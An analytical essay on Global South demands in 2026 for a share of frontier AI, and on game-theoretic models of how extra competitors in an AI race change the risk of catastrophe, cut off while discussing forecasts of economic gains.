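# Whether the Global South Should Demand a Share of Advanced AI, and How the Demand Changes the Risk

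## What is being asked for, and by whom

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which diplomats call the Global South, mostly use what these companies make, if they use frontier AI at all. In 2026 many of their governments publicly asked for a share of the technology. China often votes with them at the United Nations, but it builds frontier AI itself and so belongs with the countries that have it to share.

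The possible gains explain much of the interest. *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the World Bank thinks AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, if they act quickly on electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to boost sub-Saharan Africa's economy by about 4 per cent over ten years, under the right circumstances. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Prominent researchers also warn that AI could destroy humanity, including people in countries that had no part in building it.

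Few organisations build frontier models because the work takes money, chips, electricity and rare skills all at once. A developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. The electricity requirement alone rules out many countries. Ross Matzkin-Bridger of the Nuclear Scaling Initiative said in Delhi in December that a single data centre needs anywhere from tens of megawatts to a gigawatt (Asianet Newsable, *Global Tech Summit*, 2026). *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (Grigorian, 2026) argues that public debt also leaves most developing countries little room for costly industrial policies. Two coalitions of Southern campaigners claim that a few American and Chinese corporations control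 over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). That figure comes from an advocacy text, though the general concentration of capacity isn't in dispute.

### Seven things a country might mean by a share

Speakers at summits tend to run several requests together. They come apart as follows.

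1. A say in the rules is a seat, and preferably a vote, wherever governments settle what AI developers may do. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026, gives every government an equal seat, according to the UN announcement in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).
2. Use of models means running somebody else's model, usually over the internet and for a fee. Kenyans who pay about $20 a month for ChatGPT, a case in Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models, Says Amitabh Kant* (2026), have this form of share. They never hold the model itself, and the provider can change the price or end the service.
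3. Model weights are the trained parameters, as files. A developer that publishes them has made an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter. DeepSeek has released its leading models in this way.
4. Computing power covers the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity they draw. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google already have data centres in South Africa, as allAfrica's *South Africa* noted, although a country that hosts a building doesn't necessarily get to decide who computes in it.
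5. A frontier programme is an effort to train models that match the best in the world. China has one in effect, spread over several companies.
6. Money or ownership means a part of the income from AI, through a fund, a tax or a stake in the companies. The UN has a proposal for an AI fund. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, that the proposal would pass to the session beginning in September and that it was too early to talk about figures.
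7. Safety knowledge is the ability to test a model, audit it and judge how dangerous it is. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to supply some of this. It has 40 members under Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, and its preliminary report, as EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) relates, came with a warning that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth in capabilities.

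This list leaves out "capacity-building", the most common term in UN documents, because it covers several of the items. It can mean data centres, university courses, or a government office that knows how to audit a model, so a minister who asks for capacity could want any of these.

### The demands of 2026

At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February, the year's first large gathering, Amitabh Kant said that India alone supplies nearly 33 per cent of the data that global companies use to refine their language models. That percentage is hard to check, since AI companies seldom disclose where their data comes from. Kant, a former head of the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, complained that these companies could end up selling the improved models back at high prices. He wanted the countries of the South to build their own models, on their own data and for their own needs. Philip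 Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, made a narrower request for prices that reflect what the Global South can afford, as he considered $20 a month too much for many people.

Cheaper subscriptions would still miss many people. Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, reports figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, showing that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 per cent in low-income ones. In the least developed countries, the median price of a mobile data package is 6.1 per cent of income per head.

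The Geneva Dialogue on 6 and 7 July drew representatives of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants, by Donmez's account. The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions beforehand, which are probably the year's best evidence of what governments want because they go beyond what speakers happened to say on the day. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The published summary doesn't separate Southern governments from Northern ones, so it can't show that the South in particular ranks safety lower.

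UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the opening to press for wider access for the billions of people AI has not reached, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, said countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. He recommended open-source AI, which each country could adapt to its own needs. He also credited China with filling the gap through the UN, so his recommendation may reflect China's interests. The Association for Progressive Communications statement asked for "global public compute" and for the climate-treaty principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which rich countries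 have heavier duties.

It is unclear how much influence a seat in Geneva brings. At the UN's AI for Good summit that week, someone asked Baerbock how the Global South could get real power over the rules and avoid "a performative seat at the table". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that she conceded that agreement among 193 member states was almost impossible.

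At the World AI Conference in Shanghai later in July, China courted the same governments with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global rules. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, the former president of Mongolia, welcomed cooperation but objected to early regulation. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities and take part in the AI economy. China also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization that month, with 29 signatory countries according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

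In September, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who presided over the General Assembly's annual debate, said in his closing remarks that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier. Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told a Security Council session on AI that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or receive standards they had little part in writing. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the same session. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, feared dependence on both foreign technologies and foreign rules. Outlook India reported that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, asked the countries of the South to share the tools they develop and to keep their concerns from slipping down the agenda. In the same weeks, Finland and Norway led a call for control of frontier models.

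The United States and China, the two countries with the most AI to share, disagreed in front of the countries asking for a share. At the Security Council, the American representative rejected global governance of AI development, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian trade outlet CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). President Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everybody else and intended to stay ahead.

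In November the demands turned more economic. President Prabowo Subianto of Indonesia told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that developing countries need access to AI, skills and research, and a say in where the technology goes (Jawa Pos, *Prabowo Minta Negara Berkembang Tak Cuma jadi Konsumen AI, Dorong Akses Ristek*). That same week President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa was in Silicon Valley looking for investors. According to allAfrica's *Ramaphosa Wants South Africans to Own the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he wanted South Africans to build and own AI businesses, and warned that data centres alone would not be enough. Earlier in the trip he had listed advanced computing among the fields where he hoped for cooperation.

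On 24 or 25 November (reports differ), the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) summarises the draft as opposing a monopoly on AI by a few states and companies, calling for broader access for developing countries and leaving out military uses. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is the sponsor's own description. Most accounts give 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, which may be a slip because it gives the same figure for a trade resolution on the same day.

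The 79 votes for the Russian draft are not a reliable count of the countries that want a share, partly because a vote on a Russian text is also a vote on Russia. A Chinese resolution of July 2024, which likewise asked for wider access for developing countries, had the support of 140 states, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). Brazil, India and China voted for the Russian draft, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported, but Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue, due in New York in May 2027. Cuba spoke for a role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies, and Canada objected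 mainly on procedural grounds. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

Sorted by the seven forms, the main requests look like this.

| Who asked | Where, in 2026 | Form of share |
|---|---|---|
| Kant, India | Delhi, February | National models, short of a frontier programme |
| Thigo, Kenya | Delhi, February | Use of models |
| Governments, in written submissions | Geneva, July | Capacity-building, form unspecified |
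| Southern campaign coalitions | Geneva, July | Computing power; a say in the rules |
| Enkhbayar, Mongolia | Shanghai, July | Cooperation, form unspecified |
| Wagner, DR Congo | New York, September | A say in the rules |
| Jaishankar, India | New York, September | A say in the rules; use of shared tools |
| Prabowo, Indonesia | Shenzhen, November | Use of models; a say in the rules; skills |
| Ramaphosa, South Africa | Silicon Valley, November | Ownership; computing power |
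| Cuba | New York, November | A say in the rules; use of models |
| Zambia | New York, November | Money, to take part in the talks |

Nobody in the table asked for a frontier programme. Kant and Ramaphosa came closest, but a model that serves Indian languages well need not rival the best in the world, and Ramaphosa was describing a national industry. Cost must be part of the reason, and a judgement about what is useful may be another. Zenobia Chan argues in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026) that who builds the most capable model matters less to her region than whether the technology is affordable, locally relevant and continuously available. Buyers also have more suppliers to choose from, since China, India and the Gulf states are all widening their offers, as Dhanani observes in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (2026).

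The table is a sample of what the press reported, and public speeches may not reflect what a ministry wants in private. Ambitions could also grow, since a frontier programme would need computing power and trained researchers, among other things.

### Two opposed arguments

According to one argument, every further contender for the frontier makes a disaster more likely. A developer can go faster by testing less. If it is far ahead, it has time to be careful, but if rivals are close behind, being careful might lose it the lead, and each new rival adds to that pressure. An unsafe system would ruin the newcomer's own people along with everyone else, so a country that demands the means to compete gains a small chance of winning but raises the chance of disaster by more. On this view, it should hold back even if the present distribution of AI is unfair. Formal models of an AI race, in which competitors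 trade safety for speed, make this argument precise.

The other argument rests on how large the gains could be. If safe advanced AI makes the world many times richer and the winner has to share part of the gains, even a country that finishes last could live far better than it does today, so being behind would matter little. Competitors would also have little reason to cut corners to finish first if second place were nearly as good. On this view, demanding a share can itself reduce the danger, because a credible promise to share leaves competitors with much less to fight over. The Global South should therefore press for that promise early, while no one knows who will win.

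### A small game

Both arguments are about how competitors respond to one another, and game theory is the usual tool for that. A competitor here is a state or company that could itself reach the frontier first, not someone who only uses a model or receives money from its owner. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one competitor, averaged over what might happen when chance plays a part.

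In this example, which uses invented numbers, two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to take care or cut safety. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, and a loss or a disaster is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one cuts safety, that one always wins. A winner that cut safety causes a disaster 30 per cent of the time, and one that took care never does. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first.

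| | B takes care | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| A cuts safety | 70, 0 | 35, 35 |

The 70 comes from a certain win that is safe seven times in ten. The 35 is half of that because each competitor then wins only half the time.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. If both competitors take care, either can move from 50 to 70 by cutting safety, so that is not an equilibrium. If only one takes care, that one gets 0 and could get 35 by cutting safety too, so that is not an equilibrium either. If both cut safety, either would fall from 35 to 0 by taking care, so this is the only equilibrium. Both would prefer 50 each, but they end up with 35 each and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma.

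A model like this can show that a bad result needs neither malice nor stupidity. It can also show which assumption the result depends on. Raise the chance of disaster after a careless win from 30 to 60 per cent, and cutting safety against a careful opponent brings 40, which is less than the 50 from taking care. Mutual care then becomes an equilibrium as well. (Mutual carelessness remains one, at 20 each, so the competitors could still end up in the wrong place.)

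The chance of disaster is an assumption in the model, so the model can't establish whether 30 or 60 is nearer the truth. Its four cells also leave out that real developers choose more than once, watch each other, sign agreements and answer to governments. And the game scores a rival's safe win as zero, the same as a disaster, which few people would accept if the rival shared the proceeds.

Most of the countries in the record of 2026 are not players in the game. They have no frontier programme, so they cannot choose between care and haste, but a disaster would affect them as surely as it would affect A and B.

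## How an extra competitor changes the risk of disaster

The game between A and B has only two competitors, so it can't show how a newcomer changes the danger. That requires a model in which the number of competitors can vary. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in *Racing to the Precipice*, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Many later models of an AI race either extend it or deliberately depart from it.

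### How the race works

Each of n competitors has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and a ceiling μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses its safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the competitor with the highest score builds the AI first. A competitor with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 scores 0.2, so it loses to one with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.4.

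The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, which in this example is 90 per cent. The safety of the losers' AIs makes no difference, because the losers never get to switch them on.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A competitor that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. If e = 0, it doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. The game between A and B used e = 1.

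The maximum capability a competitor can have, μ, determines how much capability matters relative to precautions. Taking full precautions lowers a competitor's score by one point. If μ is 4, skill and resources can separate two competitors by up to four points, so dropping precautions often won't close the gap. If μ is 0.5, a competitor that drops every precaution beats any rival that keeps all of them. A higher μ lowers the risk in every version of the model, but Armstrong and colleagues think μ depends largely on the technology, so policy can do little to change it.

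They look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the competitors know.

### If nobody knows who is strong

Suppose that competitors know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The assumption fits less well now that developers publish test scores for their models.

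The n competitors are identical, so they all choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of watching someone else win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or es. So it gains ε × es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. So it loses ε/n.

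In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so safety is s = μ/(en) and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Once μ reaches en, safety is at its maximum of 1 and the risk is 0.

An extra competitor reduces the expected loss from cutting corners, because each competitor is now less likely to be the one whose carelessness affects the outcome. It doesn't increase the reward for cutting corners, at least not at any given level of safety. This differs a little from the usual picture of a race, in which more competitors simply means more pressure.

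As an illustration, set μ at 1. The formula then gives these risks of disaster.

| Competitors | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of competitors. Two competitors pose the same risk as four with half as much enmity. Reducing either factor therefore lowers the risk, and reducing enmity could in principle offset the effect of adding a competitor.

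Each additional competitor also raises the risk by less than the one before. At e = 1, the third adds 17 percentage points and the sixth adds 3. The effect of a newcomer therefore depends heavily on how one counts the existing competitors. A third country joining the United States and China would raise the risk substantially, but one more company would change it little because there are already at least five. The model doesn't show which count is right, so people who argue from it should say which they are using.

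In the right-hand column, the risk rises from zero to one in three when a third competitor joins. Two competitors with moderate enmity could race with no risk of disaster and have no warning that a third would make the race dangerous.

### If competitors know only their own strength

A competitor that knows its own capability, x, can fit its safety to it. The most capable competitor always wins in this version, so a competitor's chance of winning is the chance that all n − 1 others are weaker, or (x/μ)^(n−1). Let s′ stand for how fast safety rises with capability. If s′ is close to 1, stronger competitors spend nearly all their extra strength on safety. Their scores then bunch together, and a small cut in safety overtakes many rivals. Balancing gain against loss as before, and cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves

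es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x

In the solution, a competitor with capability x chooses safety s = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if its capability is above en − e + 1. Weak competitors therefore cut corners, but strong ones are careful because they expect to win anyway and cutting corners would mostly add risk to their own victory.

The overall risk is an average over the possible winners. If μ is below en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). If μ is above that, the risk is (en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n).

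In this version, an extra competitor can make the race safer. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 0.047 with two competitors and about 0.040 with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak competitors take risks here, and that with more competitors the strongest is less likely to be weak.

This exception holds only while there are few competitors. Again as an illustration, the risk of disaster is 0.031 with three or four competitors, 0.040 with five, 0.064 with six and 0.125 with seven, so it falls at first and then climbs well past where it started. Each newcomer also raises the threshold, en − e + 1, below which a competitor cuts corners. With seven competitors, the threshold reaches its maximum and everybody cuts corners. Anyone who cites the reversal in support of a new programme would have to show that capability matters a great deal and that the field is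 still small, and even then the risk would fall by only a percentage point or two.

The private-information formula also fails when competitors have no enmity. With e = 0 and μ = 1, it gives a risk of 1/(n + 1), or one in three with two competitors, even though competitors who don't care who wins have no reason to cut safety. This happens because the solution at e = 0 is s = x, so safety rises one for one with capability, 1 − s′ is zero, and the derivation divides by zero. Very small values of e give nearly the same strange answer, because scores then bunch so tightly that even a tiny cut in safety decides the race. A later version of the model that includes luck fixes this problem, with safety going to 1 as enmity goes to 0. The private-information figures for friendly competitors are therefore not very reliable.

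### If everyone can see everyone

When all capabilities are public, the outcome of the race depends on the top two competitors and the gap between them, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must set its own safety below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore set its safety no higher than Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. As the gap narrows, the leader goes from being able to take every precaution to being able to take almost none.

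Averaging over the gaps that chance might produce gives a risk of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the risk is that expression plus (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n). For example, at μ = 1 the two versions with information compare as follows.

| Competitors | Own strength known, e = 1 | Own strength known, e = 0.5 | All strengths known, e = 1 | All strengths known, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
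| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In every column, the risk rises with the number of competitors. Every figure is also higher than the matching one for competitors that know nothing, the result that most surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two competitors at e = 0.5, the risk rises from zero when they know nothing to about one in two when they have knowledge.

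### A newcomer far behind

The public version gives a country far from the frontier its best reply to the argument for holding back. Take a leader with capability 1.5 and a runner-up with 1.1, at e = 1. The gap is 0.4, so the leader sets safety at 0.4 and the risk is 0.6. A newcomer with capability 0.6 changes nothing, because the gap between first and second is still 0.4. A newcomer with 1.4 shrinks the gap to 0.1 and drives the risk up to 0.9. (One with 2.3 would take the lead by 0.8 and bring the risk down to 0.2, but no developing country is in a position to try that.)

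The table shows risk rising with each added competitor, even though many newcomers would be harmless, because each newcomer's capability comes from the same range as everyone else's. A third competitor therefore has a two in three chance of being among the two most capable, and a sixth has a one in three chance. The newcomers that rank near the top raise the average risk. A country with little computing power and few trained researchers has a lower chance of ranking that high, so the table overstates the effect of its entry.

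This holds only if the leaders know that the newcomer is far behind. If they know nothing about anyone's strength, each knows only that it has one more rival. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, describe a case where a laggard was mistaken for a leader. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried its own programme. By the time it learned the truth, in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A government that announces a frontier AI programme mainly to impress voters could likewise make the leaders hurry, even if the programme is modest.

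The other cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss fit the point about distant newcomers fairly well. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not race for them, which the researchers attribute partly to a gap that everyone could see. South Africa secretly built its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival sped up in response. But the researchers chose these cases to illustrate an existing model. There are other plausible explanations, especially for South Africa, whose neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up.

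The original model also assumes that the state with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let luck affect the race. In their version, each state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on a number m, which they call decisiveness. When m is very large, the better performer always wins, as in the original model, and when m is small, the outcome is close to a lottery. For example, a state that trails by 0.4 wins about 2 per cent of the time if m is 10 and about 12 per cent of the time if m is 5. Because a trailing state can win, its carelessness can add to the risk of disaster. But cutting corners improves a state's chances less when luck matters more, and this effect is usually stronger, so more decisive races are more dangerous in most of the settings they tried.

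Luck also changes whether openness is safer. In the plotted example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of every competitor's strength is safer than private knowledge unless m is above about 6. This helps a newcomer that is far behind, because openness about its weakness also stops the leaders from reacting to it.

Perhaps the condition most likely to fail is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the base case of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), any competitor can cause one, whether or not it wins. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, two competitors create a 19 per cent risk and three create a 27 per cent risk, even if the third is hopelessly behind and the other two don't react to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied an intermediate case in which the loser's safety has some effect on the risk. They found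 that the larger this effect, the less careful both states become, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to rely on the other's.

How much risk an extra competitor adds depends on whether a weak system can cause a disaster. If only frontier systems can, a programme several years behind adds little risk of its own. But if it kept going, it would eventually reach dangerous capabilities, perhaps with fewer people checking its work than the leaders had.

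### Other models of the race

Most of the formal work models only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does too, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private actors and smaller states. Emery-Xu and colleagues remark that safety falls as the number of states rises, but their model has only two states, and that number is fixed in their formula. Jensen and colleagues write their equations for n players but solve them for two, and they don't let players enter or leave. So neither of these last two models can confirm or refute the claim that an extra competitor raises the risk, though people might well cite both in support of it.

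Jensen and colleagues model what happens when a lagging competitor gets help. Competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and an outsider can subsidise one competitor's purchases. When better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe, a moderate subsidy does less for safety if it goes to the less productive competitor than if it goes to the more productive one, because narrowing the gap leads both to cut corners on safety. When performance and safety go together, helping the less productive competitor can be the better choice. A subsidy so large that nobody else can compete makes the race safe whoever gets it, because rivals no longer threaten the recipient. These findings come from a computer search over selected values, and Jensen and colleagues say they are not proofs.

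*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) does vary the number of competitors, but it models the race quite differently. Developers work through a series of steps towards a prize, either safely or unsafely. Unsafe developers go faster but may suffer a setback in which they lose everything they have gained. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating an equilibrium.

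Suppose a race is near its finish and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Developers as a group do better with safety whenever the chance of a setback is above 0.33, however many of them there are. But safety spreads among them only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(n × H × v), where n is the number of developers, v is the speed advantage and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. With v at 1.5, this threshold is 0.78 for two developers, 0.88 for three and 0.94 for five. So if the chance of a setback is 0.85, safety spreads among two developers but not among three. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one careless developer, who then wins.

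It is some reassurance that two such different models agree on the direction, but Han and colleagues' model leaves out harm to anyone outside the race. In the basic version, a setback hits only the careless developer. When they let it hit the other developers too, the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. They also find that when the risk of a setback is below 0.33, haste is better for the group and regulation does harm, but this shouldn't be applied to a disaster that would fall on billions of bystanders. When the finish is far off, more competitors again widen the conflict between individual and group, but developers are then more cautious than is good for them as a group.

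*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between companies rather than states. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI models more capable. Danger accumulates each month, faster as models get stronger and more slowly as safety knowledge grows, so a slower race is usually safer. A company accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the accumulated danger by at least 5.0 per cent when there are two companies, 8.3 per cent when there are three and 10.6 per cent when there are four. The companies therefore put 11, 50 and 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, respectively, and the chance of catastrophe is 53, 75 and 81 per cent. A fifth company does not raise these figures further, because the other four are already at the limit.

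The risk rises with the number of companies for two reasons. Each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds, much as in the no-information case above, and each newcomer is one more rival from whom to take the prize. Gan took the 75 per cent for three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so the percentages are not estimates, and only the change from one to the next is a result. That change also depends on the assumption that, when all companies move at the same pace, the total danger is the same however many there are. If each company instead brings a fixed danger of its own, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

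### What the result rests on

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, everyone chooses once, but real competitors can see a rival coming and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment. Disaster becomes possible once the better system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In the pattern of behaviour they describe, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead races until its system is a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

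While a distant newcomer is behind, its racing does no direct harm, because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. But the leader's pause lasts only as long as the newcomer stays behind, so a programme that catches up quickly could end the pause before safety research is finished. A programme that is harmless at first may therefore not stay harmless, and the speed at which it gains on the leaders may be a better guide to the risk than its current position.

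Laggards may also behave worse than the original model allows. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When enmity is high, a wider gap means more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of that work. A similar result appears in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A country might take more chances if it saw a foreign monopoly on AI as a threat to its existence than if the monopoly merely disappointed it.

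The model assumes that enmity, e, is the same between every pair of competitors. The United States and China have more to fear from each other than either has from Brazil or Indonesia, and the model can't represent that difference. If a newcomer arrived as part of a settlement that made everybody less hostile, the risk could fall. In the no-information case with μ at 1, going from two competitors at e = 1 to three at e = 0.6 lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.44. A promise to share the winnings, such as the Windfall Clause (a pledge by a company to give away part of any extremely large profit from AI), is one way to try to reduce hostility. If the newcomer took sides in an existing quarrel and increased enmity, the risk would rise.

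The remaining assumption is that all competitors are alike before their capabilities are assigned at random. This makes distant newcomers look more dangerous than they are, and it ignores differences in influence. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) adapted the race model of Han and colleagues by placing developers in networks, where each competes only with those it is linked to. When every developer had the same number of links, little changed. When a few had very many links and most had few, unsafe behaviour became rarer in almost all settings. They suggest that regulating a small, well-connected minority could lead the rest to behave more safely too. They did not test what happens when a developer joins, but in such a race, a newcomer that hardly anyone competes with or copies would presumably matter less than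 the formulas suggest.

The risk also depends on what counts as one competitor. Armstrong and colleagues think the most useful way to influence the number of competitors is to encourage groups to merge. Ten governments that pool their money in a single frontier programme add one competitor instead of as many as ten. A government that buys into an existing programme adds none, but it makes that programme stronger. In the public version of the model, this lowers the risk if the programme was already in the lead, because it widens the gap between first and second place. If the programme was second, the investment narrows the gap and the leader has to cut back on safety.

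## What being left behind costs

A country that stays out of the race puts no extra pressure on the leaders, but it has to rely on whatever benefits reach it from the winners. Whether it should stay out depends partly on how bad relying on them would be, and if the abundance argument is right, it might not be bad at all.

### The abundance argument

Suppose AI makes the world a hundred times richer, and a country's share of world income falls to a tenth of what it is today. Its people would still be ten times richer than they are now. That first tenfold rise would pay for clean water, medicine, schools and decent housing. A second tenfold rise would presumably go on things people want less badly, so missing it would hurt less than missing the first.

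The idea is older than the current AI boom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which says that people should build machines far more intelligent than themselves only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. In a 2018 talk, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, used the word "Paretotopia" for a future in which nearly everybody is much better off. (Economists call a change that helps some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement.) Drexler argued that when the total is enormous, a competitor who fights for all of it could lose everything while trying to gain little more than a share would bring.

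In a paper on public policy for superintelligent AI, first circulated in 2016, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn also argued that everyone alive faces the risk from AI, so in fairness everyone should get some of the gain as compensation.

The base-10 logarithm of income relative to today is a common way to express that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. Today's income scores 0, and each tenfold rise adds one point. On this scale, a country whose share of world income falls to a tenth loses one point, however rich the world becomes. That point is everything the country would have gained by keeping its share if the world grows tenfold, half of it if the world grows a hundredfold, and a third if it grows a thousandfold. The loss therefore shrinks only relative to the country's potential gain, or to what a disaster would take away.

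The loss itself shrinks only if extra income loses value faster than the logarithm implies. For example, if the value of an income x times today's is 1 − 1/x, going from ten times today's income to a hundred times adds 0.09, while going from a thousand times to ten thousand times adds only 0.0009. Nobody has data on people a thousand times richer than people today, so it is hard to say which curve is right.

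Either way, the argument holds only if the gains are large, they reach countries that don't own the technology, and a country's rank doesn't matter in itself. A country could believe any one of these without believing the others.

### How large the gains might be

Down To Earth's *AI can lift sub-Saharan Africa’s GDP by 4% if key barriers addressed* (2026) describes two forecasts from the IMF's July report. Under current conditions, AI raises the region's productivity by 0.2 per cent and output by about 0.4 per cent over ten years. If governments improve infrastructure and encourage wider adoption, productivity rises by about 2.1 per cent and output by nearly 4 per cent. So most of the forecast gain depends on things like electricity and broadband. About half of the region's people lack reliable power, and only 38 per cent of Africans used the internet in 2024.

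Global estimates are modest too. The IMF thinks that effective adoption could add up to 0.5 per cent a year to world growth, according to Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*. But Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF said that evidence so far from whole economies showed a much smaller effect than the scale of investment might suggest. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would add only one or two per cent to American output over ten years. He counted tasks that AI could then do at a profit, so his figure may already be out of date.

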